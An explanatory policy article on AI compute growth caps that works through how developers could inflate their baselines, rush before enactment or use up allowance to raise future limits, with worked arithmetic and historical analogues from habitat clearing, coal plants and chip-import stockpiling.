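# Baseline inflation, pre-enactment rushes and ratchet effects in AI growth caps

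## What an AI growth cap measures and how its starting point can be gamed

An AI growth cap is a rule that limits how fast an AI developer may increase some measured quantity, usually the computing power it uses for research and training. Under a cap of 50% a year, a firm could reach 1.5 times this year's level next year and 2.25 times the year after. The cap is one of several proposals for "pacing" AI, which means letting development continue, but slowly enough for safety work and the law to keep up. Interest in pacing grew in 2026, as AI companies reported that their models were taking over the work of building the next ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says its Claude models led almost none of that work at the start of the year and 26% of it by August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

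A cap that limits growth to 50% needs a starting figure, and every later limit is a multiple of that figure. A firm that expects the cap can gain by raising its starting figure, either by computing more or by falsely claiming to have done so. Once the cap is in force, the firm may also benefit from using up allowance it doesn't need. No growth cap on AI compute appears to be in force anywhere, so there are no observations of AI firms doing any of this. The available evidence is by analogy, from fishing fleets, chemical makers and Soviet factories that worked under limits based on their own past activity.

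### Compute, and what to count

"Compute" is short for computing power. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that people quote them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^24. Growth rates can be quoted the same way. A quantity that rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year grows by a factor of 10^0.2, which is about 1.58, or 58% growth. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, it more than triples annually.

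Research compute is a wider category that covers all the computing a firm uses to develop better models, including experiments, failed runs, the generation of training data and the final training run. It excludes the computing that serves customers. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the Substack writer felipecalerof estimates that the final run is about 10% of research compute, but concedes that this figure rests mostly on an estimate for one lab in one year. If it is roughly right, a limit on the size of a single training run leaves most of a firm's research compute unrestricted.

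Regulators like compute because it is physical. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), compute is attractive because it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure and only a few companies have much of it. But Casper (2025) points out that a rule based on compute is only as practical as its accounting standards, and that several ambiguities about what to count remain unresolved. felipecalerof would add up FLOP across all activities, including failed runs, arguing that hours of chip time are easier to game. Others would count the hours and convert different chips to a common standard. A cap's rules have to settle what to count and how before anyone can calculate a firm's starting figure.

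### Ceilings, caps and baselines

An absolute ceiling is a fixed limit that takes no account of what anyone did before, such as a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. A growth cap limits the rate of increase instead, and so it needs a baseline: the starting figure from which permitted growth counts. Regulators would normally take the baseline from a baseline period, meaning the year or years whose activity determines it. The amount a firm may then use in one period is its allowance. If the baseline is B and the permitted growth rate is g, the allowance t years later is

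B × (1 + g)^t

The growth rate gets most of the public argument, but B multiplies everything.

The main reason to prefer a growth cap to a pause or a fixed ceiling, despite its awkward starting figure, is what felipecalerof and others call an overhang. While a pause or fixed ceiling holds, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train, so the gap widens between what firms do and what they could do. When a six-month pause ends, firms quickly close that gap. If the limit never ends, it becomes cheaper to break each year, and more actors can afford to break it. A limit that rises slowly relieves some of this pressure. The argument is plausible but not settled. The same essay acknowledges that a restriction lasting years might cut demand for chips and so slow the hardware progress that feeds the overhang, and that company-level caps would bind only the leaders while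 followers caught up.

### The proposals

Cleo Nardo made an early and unusually exact proposal in March 2023. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would have humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050, against a trend at the time of about 0.5. Nardo took 10^24 FLOP as the level for 2022, backdating the anchor so that nobody could win a looser limit by stalling the talks, and the rest follows from one line:

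log10(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

That gives 1.58 × 10^24 FLOP for 2023, 6.31 × 10^24 for 2026 and 10^25 for 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4 used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25, about eighteen times the limit for the year of its release, and would have had to wait until March 2029 under this schedule. Nardo proposed the schedule as a shared target, like the 2°C climate goal, and left the policy to others. The suggested measure is a model's "effective training footprint" rather than its raw FLOP. It includes the footprint of any earlier model the new one builds on, and it rises in proportion when a new algorithm makes training more efficient, so that developers can't use better algorithms to get around the limit.

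Nardo's target needs a single baseline for the whole world, and that baseline is in the past, so no firm can raise it by training more.

The June 2026 essay by felipecalerof is closer to something a regulator might administer. Each company would face a hard cap on its total research compute in a year, with a progressive tax on use just below the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would guard against a company using its whole annual budget on one giant model or disguising research as something else. The caps could rise over time at an adjustable rate, and a company with an approved safety case could earn a higher one. The essay leaves open where the caps should start, which is the most important question for gaming. If the regulator set the same rising cap for every company, no firm's past use would affect it. But AI firms differ greatly in size, so a common cap would either force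 the largest to shrink or leave the small ones unlimited. Regulators would be strongly tempted to set each company's cap from its own past use, which would give every company a baseline to inflate.

Other proposals avoid baselines altogether. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options from a group that forecasts AI development:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
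- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which would leave 5% for making models more capable;
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

None of these options depends on a firm's past activity. In November, two members of the group made the second option more specific. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, with audited disclosures. The company in their sample disclosure uses 64% of its compute for such research, so the cut would be drastic. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year,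 though they say they have little confidence in the details. A cap set as a share of compute requires only the current year's total, but it gives firms an incentive to buy more compute for any purpose, because a larger total allows more research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September for slowing down without halting, and has since proposed a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, added "speed limits" to a list of five principles for legislation. Amodei suggests that a significantly more capable model should not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days after its completion, and that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted only 14 days, along with a delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to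 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A waiting period is a fixed limit and not a growth cap, so a firm can't weaken it by inflating its past compute. It has other weaknesses, such as the difficulty of defining when a model is finished.

### The law in December 2026

The nearest thing to a growth cap in any legal text is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic members of the US House and one Republican. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would let CAISI, the AI standards centre in the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", such as compute. A bound on a rate of growth implies a starting figure, so if the clause became law and CAISI used it this way, someone would have to write rules for setting that figure. Most of the bill's measures would take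 effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. The delay would also give firms ample time to inflate their starting figures.

The draft is far from becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the president is a Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI statute uncertain. California is at an even earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

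Compute figures in other bills can be mistaken for growth caps. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, used 10^26 operations to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that crossing this threshold would trigger reporting duties. A firm that reported could still grow at any rate. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses 10^25 operations to define the systems whose development would stop until a new federal department had its safety rules in place; the department's head would adjust the number each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, this threshold would be an absolute ceiling, at a level GPT-4 had already passed in 2023.

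Supporters of that second bill think pacing is the wrong approach. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced it in the Senate, says the right response to a cliff is to "hit the brakes" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) adds up the waits Anthropic offered. If six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and Häggström regards even that as optimistic.

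In September, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others who oppose strong regulation worry more about losing ground to foreign rivals. The think tank IFP argues that slowing down could mean less growth and fewer cures for diseases, so governments should push resources away from automated AI research only if it crosses risk thresholds they have set carefully.

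A complete halt would need no baseline, so firms would have no reason to inflate one, but they would still have a reason to rush before it took effect. For example, a firm that expects a ban in June has a reason to finish its model in May.

### Three firms under a 50% cap

In an invented example, three firms build frontier models. In the baseline year, Leader uses 100 units of research compute, Second uses 60 and Entrant uses 10. The cap lets each firm's allowance grow by 50% a year, a little slower than Nardo's 58%.

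| Firm | Baseline year | Year 1 allowance | Year 2 allowance | Year 3 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| Second | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202.5 |
| Entrant | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 |

Entrant stays at a tenth of Leader's size for as long as the rule lasts, however good its ideas. If research compute would otherwise have grown at the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that Nardo reported for training runs, Leader would have wanted about 316 units in year 1. The cap allows it 150, so extra allowance would be very valuable to it.

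Suppose the firms learn of the cap while the baseline year is still running. Leader might bring forward experiments it had planned for later and use 120 units instead of 100. This is a *pre-enactment rush*, meaning real extra activity that a firm undertakes before a limit starts because it expects the limit. Leader gets the results of 20 more units of research straight away, and its year 1 allowance is 180 instead of 150 because it rushed during the baseline year. With an earlier baseline year, Leader might still rush to get the work done before the limit, but the rush would not raise its allowance.

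Alternatively, Leader could use 100 units and report 120, which would give it the same allowance of 180. Both are cases of *baseline inflation*, which means raising the recorded starting figure above what an honest measurement of ordinary activity would have given. They call for different remedies. The false report costs Leader almost nothing unless someone catches it, and an auditor with access to the computing logs has a fair chance of doing so. The rush costs money but leaves accurate logs, so an audit can't remove it; only the choice of baseline period or the formula can. For anyone worried about dangerous AI, the rush is also worse in the short run, because the extra research has actually happened. The false report does its damage later, when Leader uses the inflated allowance.

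Labelling is a grey area between the two. Larsen and Dean count any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, and they acknowledge many edge cases. felipecalerof worries that a company under a cap would label its research as "inference", the computing that serves users. In the baseline year, the company has the opposite incentive, to overstate how much of its compute goes to research.

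A rush is hard to prove even with complete records, because the test is what the firm would have done without the prospect of a cap, and AI firms already grow very fast. On that same trend, going from 32 units to 100 in a year would be ordinary. If Leader reaches 120, even its own managers may not know how much of the last 20 was a response to the cap.

The third behaviour begins once the cap is in force, and it depends on the *updating rule*, the formula by which this period's use changes later allowances. Suppose next year's allowance is 150% of whatever the firm actually used this year. Second has an allowance of 90 in year 1 but needs only 70. If it stops at 70, its year 2 allowance is 105. If it uses the other 20 on experiments it doesn't much care about, its year 2 allowance is 135, which is 30 higher. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*, in which firms change their present behaviour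 because present performance sets future targets or limits. Second's report is accurate, and some of the extra experiments will probably teach it something, in which case a rule meant to slow research has led to more of it. Under the schedule in the table, which depends only on the baseline, Second would have received 135 without using the extra 20 units.

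## Calculating what a larger starting point is worth

Leader's allowance in year t is B × (1 + g)^t. If Leader manages to multiply its baseline by k, the allowance becomes

k × B × (1 + g)^t

so every later limit is k times as large, however long the cap lasts. With a recorded baseline of 120 instead of 100, k is 1.2, and Leader's first three allowances are 180, 270 and 405 instead of 150, 225 and 337.5. The gain is always 20%, but in units it grows from 30 in year 1 to 67.5 in year 3.

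### The head start in years

It helps to turn k into time. Suppose an identical firm has an honest baseline of 100. How long must it wait for the allowance that Leader has today? In s years its limit grows by a factor of (1 + g)^s, so it reaches Leader's present position when that factor equals k. Solving for s gives

s = ln k / ln(1 + g)

Neither B nor t appears in the answer, so the same percentage increase gives Entrant and Leader the same head start, and it doesn't shrink over time. At 50% growth, doubling the baseline gives a head start of 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. Leader's extra 20% gives a little over five months.

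For a cap in orders of magnitude, the calculation is easier with base-10 logarithms. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a baseline ten times larger is worth 1 / 0.2 = 5 years of growth. The March 2029 release date that *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* gives for GPT-4 follows from the same formula. GPT-4's eighteenfold overshoot is 1.25 orders of magnitude, and 1.25 / 0.2 is a little over six years, counted from the start of 2023.

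The formula also gives the benefit of the stalling that Nardo's backdated anchor was meant to prevent. Training runs were outgrowing the schedule by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so each year of delay in fixing the anchor would have doubled every later limit, which is worth a year and a half of growth under the schedule.

Strict caps make the same inflation worth more time:

| Permitted growth per year | Baseline 20% higher | Baseline doubled | Baseline ten times higher |
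|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 7.3 years | 24.2 years |
| 25% | 0.8 years | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |
| 50% | 0.4 years | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 58% (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 0.4 years | 1.5 years | 5.0 years |

At the uncapped trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, 20% more compute equals about two months of growth. Under a 10% annual cap, it equals nearly two years, so tightening the cap also increases the incentive to inflate the baseline.

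Each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. This is a good reason to look at ratios, but it also means that a 20% larger compute allowance probably yields a lead of only a fraction of a step. Someone who cares only about how capable the leading model is could reasonably accept a k of 1.2, but would have more reason to object to a k of 10.

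Whether a firm could get near 10 depends on what the cap counts. The estimate that final training runs take about a tenth of research compute rests mostly on one lab, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and spending in AI, finds a similar share at a second. Its median estimate for the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025 is 12.2%, leaving out the Hailuo video models, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. If regulators took the baseline from a firm's largest run, the firm could put half its research compute for the year into one run and raise its baseline about fivefold without buying more chips. On Nardo's schedule, that would gain three and a half years. The real multiple would be smaller, because the firm's experiments would suffer and one run can't easily use every chip it owns. The separate cap on single runs that felipecalerof proposes would come too late to protect the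 baseline. A baseline that counts all research compute would leave much less room for inflation.

### Past use under an absolute ceiling

An absolute ceiling doesn't depend on B, so Leader's extra 20 units would not increase its allowance. Leader might still rush, as it would before a ban, to finish a run that the ceiling will soon forbid. It could also stockpile, which the AI Futures Project counts among the biggest weaknesses of a temporary pause, because companies might generate training data early and save it for later. But these strategies gain a firm only a model or a dataset, and both become outdated. Under a growth cap, the firm gets the model and also a larger allowance every year.

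### The expected gain from one extra unit

Before the cap exists, a firm can only guess at its reward. For one more unit of compute in the baseline period, the expected gain is

p × w × [v₁(1 + g)/(1 + r) + v₂(1 + g)²/(1 + r)² + …]

with one term for each year of the cap, where

- p is the chance that the cap takes effect and takes this firm's baseline from this period;
- w is the unit's weight in the baseline, meaning how far B rises when the firm uses one unit more;
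- v₁, v₂ and so on are what the firm would pay in each year for permission to use one more unit, on top of the cost of the computing itself;
- r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less than money now.

As of December 2026, p looks low for a US federal law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. He expects overriding a presidential veto to be pretty hard. That would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. A bill could also pass without a growth cap, or with one that uses an earlier baseline year. The calculations below set p at 20%, which may be too high.

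The weight w is 1 if the baseline is a single year. If it is an average over n years, then B = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, and an extra unit in any one of those years raises B by only 1/n. Leader's 20 extra units would add 6.7 to a three-year average, and its year 1 allowance would rise by 10 instead of 30. A firm that sees the cap coming early enough can get the full effect by adding 20 units in each of the three years, but it then pays for three times as many extra units. The weight also shrinks if firms share one industry baseline, since each firm gets only part of the increase it causes.

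The values v₁, v₂ and so on are above zero only while the cap binds, meaning the firm wants more compute than it is allowed to use. A 50% cap would bind on today's leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If growth fell below 50% for other reasons and unused allowance began to accumulate, a larger baseline would be worth nothing.

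While the cap binds, the gain from a larger baseline need not fade. One extra unit in the baseline brings 1.5 units of allowance in year 1, 2.25 in year 2 and 3.375 in year 3. Even at a 20% discount rate, the discounted value of each year's extra allowance is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times the previous year's, provided that permission for one unit keeps its value. That value may fall, because compute costs are plummeting as chips and software improve, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so a fixed number of FLOP could matter less each year. If the value of permission fell by 20% a year, the discounted yearly gains would stay level, and if it fell faster, they would shrink.

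Suppose a unit costs $100 million, so that Leader spends $10 billion a year on research compute. Anthropic's spending is of that order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Suppose also that permission to use one more unit is worth a steady $50 million a year to Leader. The terms for the first three years are then $62.5 million, $78.1 million and $97.7 million, or $238 million in all. With a 20% chance of the cap and a one-year baseline, the expected gain is $48 million from one extra unit and about $950 million from 20. A three-year average baseline cuts the gain from 20 units to about $320 million. These figures are arithmetic on assumed inputs, not a forecast. They count only the gain from a larger baseline, since use after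 the cap starts brings no further gain on this schedule.

### Where the extra compute could come from

Leader can't simply order 20 more units. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so new chips for a baseline year have to be ordered before the year begins. The chips also need a building and power. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. No firm would build one just to raise its baseline, but it might speed up one it was already building. For a firm whose computing power quadruples every year, getting every delivery one month early raises the year's total by about 12%.

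The first obstacle is probably the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's building programme that financing is probably not the first constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Axios reported in April that the industry couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand even at record spending. One firm can outbid the others, but if several firms expect the same cap and rush together, they will mostly bid for the same chips, raising the price more than the total supply.

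Renting compute is faster. When demand outran its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, equal to about half its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. So a rich firm can get a lot of compute at short notice. The Hindustan Times reports that this compute cost significantly more than Anthropic's long-term deals, but doesn't give the premium. If an extra unit of research is worth about its ordinary price of $100 million to Leader, and the larger baseline adds an expected $48 million, Leader should pay at most $148 million to rent a unit, a 48% premium.

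A firm can respond most quickly by moving chips from serving customers to research. The chips are already installed and powered, and the firm can reassign them without asking a supplier. Anthropic's filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, which is illustrative and doesn't measure any real company, gives an idea of how much compute a firm could move into research. Capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%, so moving every customer chip would raise research by 19/64, or about 30%, a head start of nearly eight months under a 50% cap. A 20% rise, like Leader's, would take two thirds of the customer chips. If the firm hears of the cap halfway through the baseline year, it can add at most 15%. By its own figures, Anthropic could add somewhat more, about 40%,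 by moving all its paid serving compute into research and internal use. In the first half of 2026, paid serving took at most 27% of its compute spending, and research and internal use took at least 66%.

Some of the other chips bring in no revenue directly. The sample company has 7% of its compute idle, but little of it is available because it consists of spares, downtime and racks that haven't started work. Another 4% goes to research that does not improve capabilities, such as safety research. Moving that compute into the baseline would raise it by about 6%. Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free access to Claude in the half-year, and moving that compute as well would add another 11%. A firm that wanted to rush without giving up much revenue would probably start by taking compute from free users and safety researchers, which is an awkward result for a cap meant to give safety work time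 to catch up.

### Subtracting the costs for Leader

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the half-year on $2.38 billion of serving compute, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, an average of about $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute. If Leader earned at the same rate and followed the sample split, it would have about 30 units serving customers, which would bring in some $20 billion a year. Moving all 30 to research would give up that revenue for research worth perhaps $3 billion.

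Moving the first unit costs far less than moving the average one. A firm that has divided its chips sensibly earns about as much from the last chip it gives to customers as from the last chip it gives to research, so moving one from customers to research costs it almost nothing. The loss grows as the firm moves more. It first turns away marginal users and postpones launches it no longer has the capacity for, and eventually cuts off its best customers. Suppose the net loss from moving one more unit starts at zero and rises by $40 million with each unit moved. The loss on all 30 units then comes to $18 billion, close to the $17 billion difference between the revenue and the research.

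Leader should keep moving units until the loss on the next one equals the expected gain from a larger baseline. How many units that is depends heavily on the value of permission, which outsiders don't know and Leader might struggle to estimate. The cap would allow Leader less than half of what it wanted in year 1, so $200 million a unit is not an absurd figure. The table gives both values.

| Chance of the cap | Baseline | Units worth moving if permission is worth $50 million | Units worth moving if permission is worth $200 million |
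|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One year | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | Three-year average | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | One year | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| 100% | Three-year average | 2.0 | 7.9 |

A three-year average cuts the rise in Leader's allowance to a ninth of what a single-year baseline would give, because Leader moves a third as many units and each counts for a third as much. This assumes that Leader learns of the cap in the last of the three years, too late to inflate the first two.

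The full rush of 20 units costs $8 billion in this model. At the lower value it loses money even if the cap is certain, because the larger allowance is worth only $4.8 billion. At the higher value it breaks even when the chance of the cap is about 42%, though Leader would still do better with a smaller rush.

So a large rush is profitable only when the firm thinks the cap is likely and values allowance highly. A small rush is profitable more often, but moving even one unit may break a service contract or permanently send a customer to a rival, and that fixed cost can exceed a gain of $48 million. The extra units also earn no allowance if legislators notice the jump and choose an earlier baseline year.

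A false report of 120 units would bring Leader the same expected gain, about $950 million at the lower value, and almost the only downside would be the risk of a penalty.

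## Testing whether announced limits cause a rush

The arithmetic for Leader implies that a firm should rush hard only when it thinks a cap is likely and values the allowance highly. Nobody can test this on AI firms yet, but landowners, power plant operators and chip buyers have known a limit was coming and had time to act first. A jump in activity before a deadline is weak evidence of a rush by itself, because the activity may have been growing anyway. The best studies therefore compare people who had good reason to fear the limit with similar people who had less reason to fear it.

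Most of these people hurried to do something before it became illegal or expensive, as an AI firm might before a ban, and had no baseline to inflate. Refrigerant makers under the ozone treaties and some fishing fleets had a stronger motive, because acting early could also earn them larger future allowances.

### Landowners who felled trees early

The US Endangered Species Act restricts what owners may do with their land only if a protected species lives there. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner in North Carolina could keep it away by cutting pines before they grew old. This was legal, and a 1996 guide for property developers called it the "scorched earth" technique. Under 1985 federal guidelines, owners had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony that moved in, and protecting 200 acres cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

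To find out how many owners did this, Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, counted the woodpecker colonies near 1,199 forest plots that surveyors had visited in 1984 and 1990. Plots with few or no colonies nearby served as the comparison group. After adjusting for the age, value and species of the trees, they estimate that an owner had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during those six years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average where the birds were most common. Across the region, they estimate that owners cut between 5,100 and 15,100 extra acres to avoid the Act, at most 1.6% of the mature pine.

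That is a small rush on average, but some owners probably rushed much more. In the areas with the most woodpeckers, owners cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that every owner harvested a little earlier. The average would fall by three years if only 10% of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. A few drastic cases hardly matter among thousands of landowners, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so even one that rushed hard would make up a large part of the industry.

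The study has some weaknesses. Woodpeckers don't settle at random, so forests with many colonies nearby may differ in ways the model did not control for. The effect is not statistically significant for colonies within five miles, where the threat should be greatest. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of those plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners could no longer cut. The government had listed the species in 1970, so owners were responding to a permanent risk rather than a new limit with a set date.

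In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) come closer to studying an announcement. They estimate that landowners brought development forward by roughly one year, and that land lost value when officials published a map of the habitat, so buyers evidently took the threat seriously. The authors called their draft "quite preliminary". Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report of a much larger rush in 1999, when North Carolina landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount in a few months after the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. That report has no comparison group, though ordinary growth could hardly explain a jump that large.

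Landholders in Queensland, Australia, had clear warning of new limits on clearing vegetation. The state parliament approved the Vegetation Management Act at the end of 1999, but the Act did not take effect until September 2000 because the premier was waiting for federal financial assistance. Clearing peaked in 1999–2000 and again in 2002–03, before the state tightened the rules. The state government responded in 2003 with an unexpected moratorium on clearing permits.

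People in Queensland call this "panic clearing", which could mean either that landholders cleared land they had never planned to clear or that they only carried out existing plans sooner. *Illuminating the biophysical, political, and cultural dimensions of tree clearing* (Simmons, 2020) compares the climate, terrain and property characteristics of land cleared in different years. In every region studied except the urban south-east, the land cleared in 1999–2000 was much like the land cleared before. Simmons suggests that landholders first brought plans forward and later moved on to unplanned clearing. A growth cap would reward either behaviour, because moving a training run from next year into the baseline year raises the baseline as much as adding a run that the firm would not otherwise have carried out.

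Simmons and co-authors also modelled forest cover across the state from 1991 to 2014, allowing for food prices, temperatures and other drivers of clearing. They estimate that a ban on large-scale clearing, in force from 2007, had prevented about 69,000 square kilometres of deforestation by 2014, plus or minus 19,000. About 19,000 square kilometres of the total was old-growth forest, but extra clearing of old growth during periods of policy uncertainty cancelled most or all of that benefit. Wilson Lab's *Frequent policy uncertainty leads to perverse outcomes for Queensland forests* (2018), a summary from the research group, attributes this to repeated changes to the law. The estimate of the extra clearing treats certain years as uncertain, so other statewide events in those years that the model left out could explain part of the effect.

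According to the University of Queensland (2018), a further study of one heavily cleared region found that the 1999 Act saved more than 19,000 hectares of old-growth trees under one set of assumptions, but increased clearing by 1,000 hectares under another because of the panic. The result depended on how much landholders would have cleared without the Act, which the researchers were unsure of even though they had good records of actual clearing. A regulator trying to prove that Leader had rushed would have the same difficulty.

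### Coal plants with little room to rush

An announced environmental limit may make pollution worse before the limit takes effect, a possibility the economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal in future will try to sell more now, the price will fall, and power plants will burn more. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf used the US Acid Rain Program to make what they believe was the first empirical test of this idea. The government proposed the program, a national limit on sulphur dioxide, in the summer of 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in November 1990, and it took effect for the dirtiest plants in January 1995.

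The comparison group was other coal plants in the same states, most of which already had to meet stricter federal sulphur standards. Before the announcement, the two groups' coal purchases had followed similar trends. If there was a rush, the dirtiest plants should have bought more coal than the others between 1991 and 1994.

The spot price of coal, meaning the price for immediate purchases outside long-term contracts, fell by about 9%, as the theory predicts. But the researchers found no general rise in coal use before the limit took effect, and the dirtiest plants switched to cleaner coal. Among plants due to come under the limit in 1995, however, those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14 to 17% relative to the others. An AI firm that raised its baseline by the same percentage would gain a head start of four to five months under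 a 50% annual growth cap.

Di Maria and colleagues offer several reasons why the rush stayed small. Most of the plants already ran close to full capacity, and four years of cheap coal could not justify expanding an old plant. Their coal contracts lasted about ten years on average, so they couldn't easily take advantage of a lower price. In some states, regulators wanted to approve each plant's plan for meeting the new limit, and plants in those states cut the sulphur in their coal more than plants elsewhere did. Di Maria and colleagues reached much the same conclusions in the version published in 2014, writing that market conditions and other regulation "largely prevented" a green paradox.

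The evidence on price is weaker than the evidence on quantity because it comes from comparing the years before and after the announcement, without a comparison group. The price had also regained much of what it had lost by 1994, and the researchers think a miners' strike may have caused this recovery.

This case does not show that AI firms wouldn't rush. The government based the dirtiest plants' allowances on the fuel they had used in 1985–87, before anyone had proposed the programme, so burning more coal in 1992 did not increase a plant's allowance. If the baseline year had been 1992, even plants that saw no benefit in cheaper coal would have had a reason to burn more.

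### Chinese purchases before US export controls

The evidence closest to AI training comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese firms in several rounds, and has pressed its allies to do the same. Each round gave buyers some warning of the next.

Cao reported from customs data that China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking tools in October 2023, as Washington updated its rules, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. The South China Morning Post's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* reports that imports from the Netherlands rose 29.5% that month, although China's trade with the European Union as a whole was falling. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and export controls on some of them were due in January. The fall in other trade is a rough comparison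 group, and it makes a general recovery in Chinese demand for European goods an unlikely explanation for the rise.

Trade data for single months are not very reliable, though. Each ASML machine costs tens of millions of euros, as the economist Sander Tordoir points out in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, so a few deliveries can move a whole country's trade statistics. Tordoir attributes the surge to firms buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Semafor reports in *China slams Washington’s ‘technological blockade’ as it rushes to buy chip-making equipment* that purchases of some kinds of equipment rose by as much as 1,000% in late 2023, but they could have started from a very low level.

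Longer periods show the scale better. China imported $25.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2024, against $18 billion in the same months of 2023 and $21.6 billion in 2022, according to figures in Mobile World Live. Growth since 2022 averaged under 10% a year. The 44% rise from 2023 looks more like a rush because 2023 was a weak year.

How much of the $25.9 billion was extra depends on what would have been normal. If imports would otherwise have returned to their 2022 level, the excess was $4.3 billion. Mobile World Live also reports that semiconductor capital spending worldwide fell by 9.8% in the first half of 2024. If Chinese imports would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion from their 2023 level, to about $16.2 billion, the excess was $9.7 billion. By these crude measures, between a sixth and three eighths of the purchases were extra.

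Even that excess may not be stockpiling. After the controls tightened, Chinese firms bought more of the less advanced equipment, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The trade journal AJOT reported that ASML's sales to China rose 21% in the second quarter of 2024, to almost half its revenue, and consisted of older systems that the controls did not cover. Some buyers probably feared that those systems would be restricted next. Others may have wanted them for new factories making ordinary chips, and would have bought them anyway. Customs data don't show whether the machines were stored or installed.

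The data on finished chips are less detailed. China's chip imports grew by a double-digit percentage before December 2024, when new US rules barred exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI data centres use. The Star's *Chip war* (2024) attributes the growth to worry about the restrictions, but the import total covers integrated circuits of every kind, so it is weak evidence of a rush for AI hardware. The figures also end in 2024, before the 2026 debate about pacing AI.

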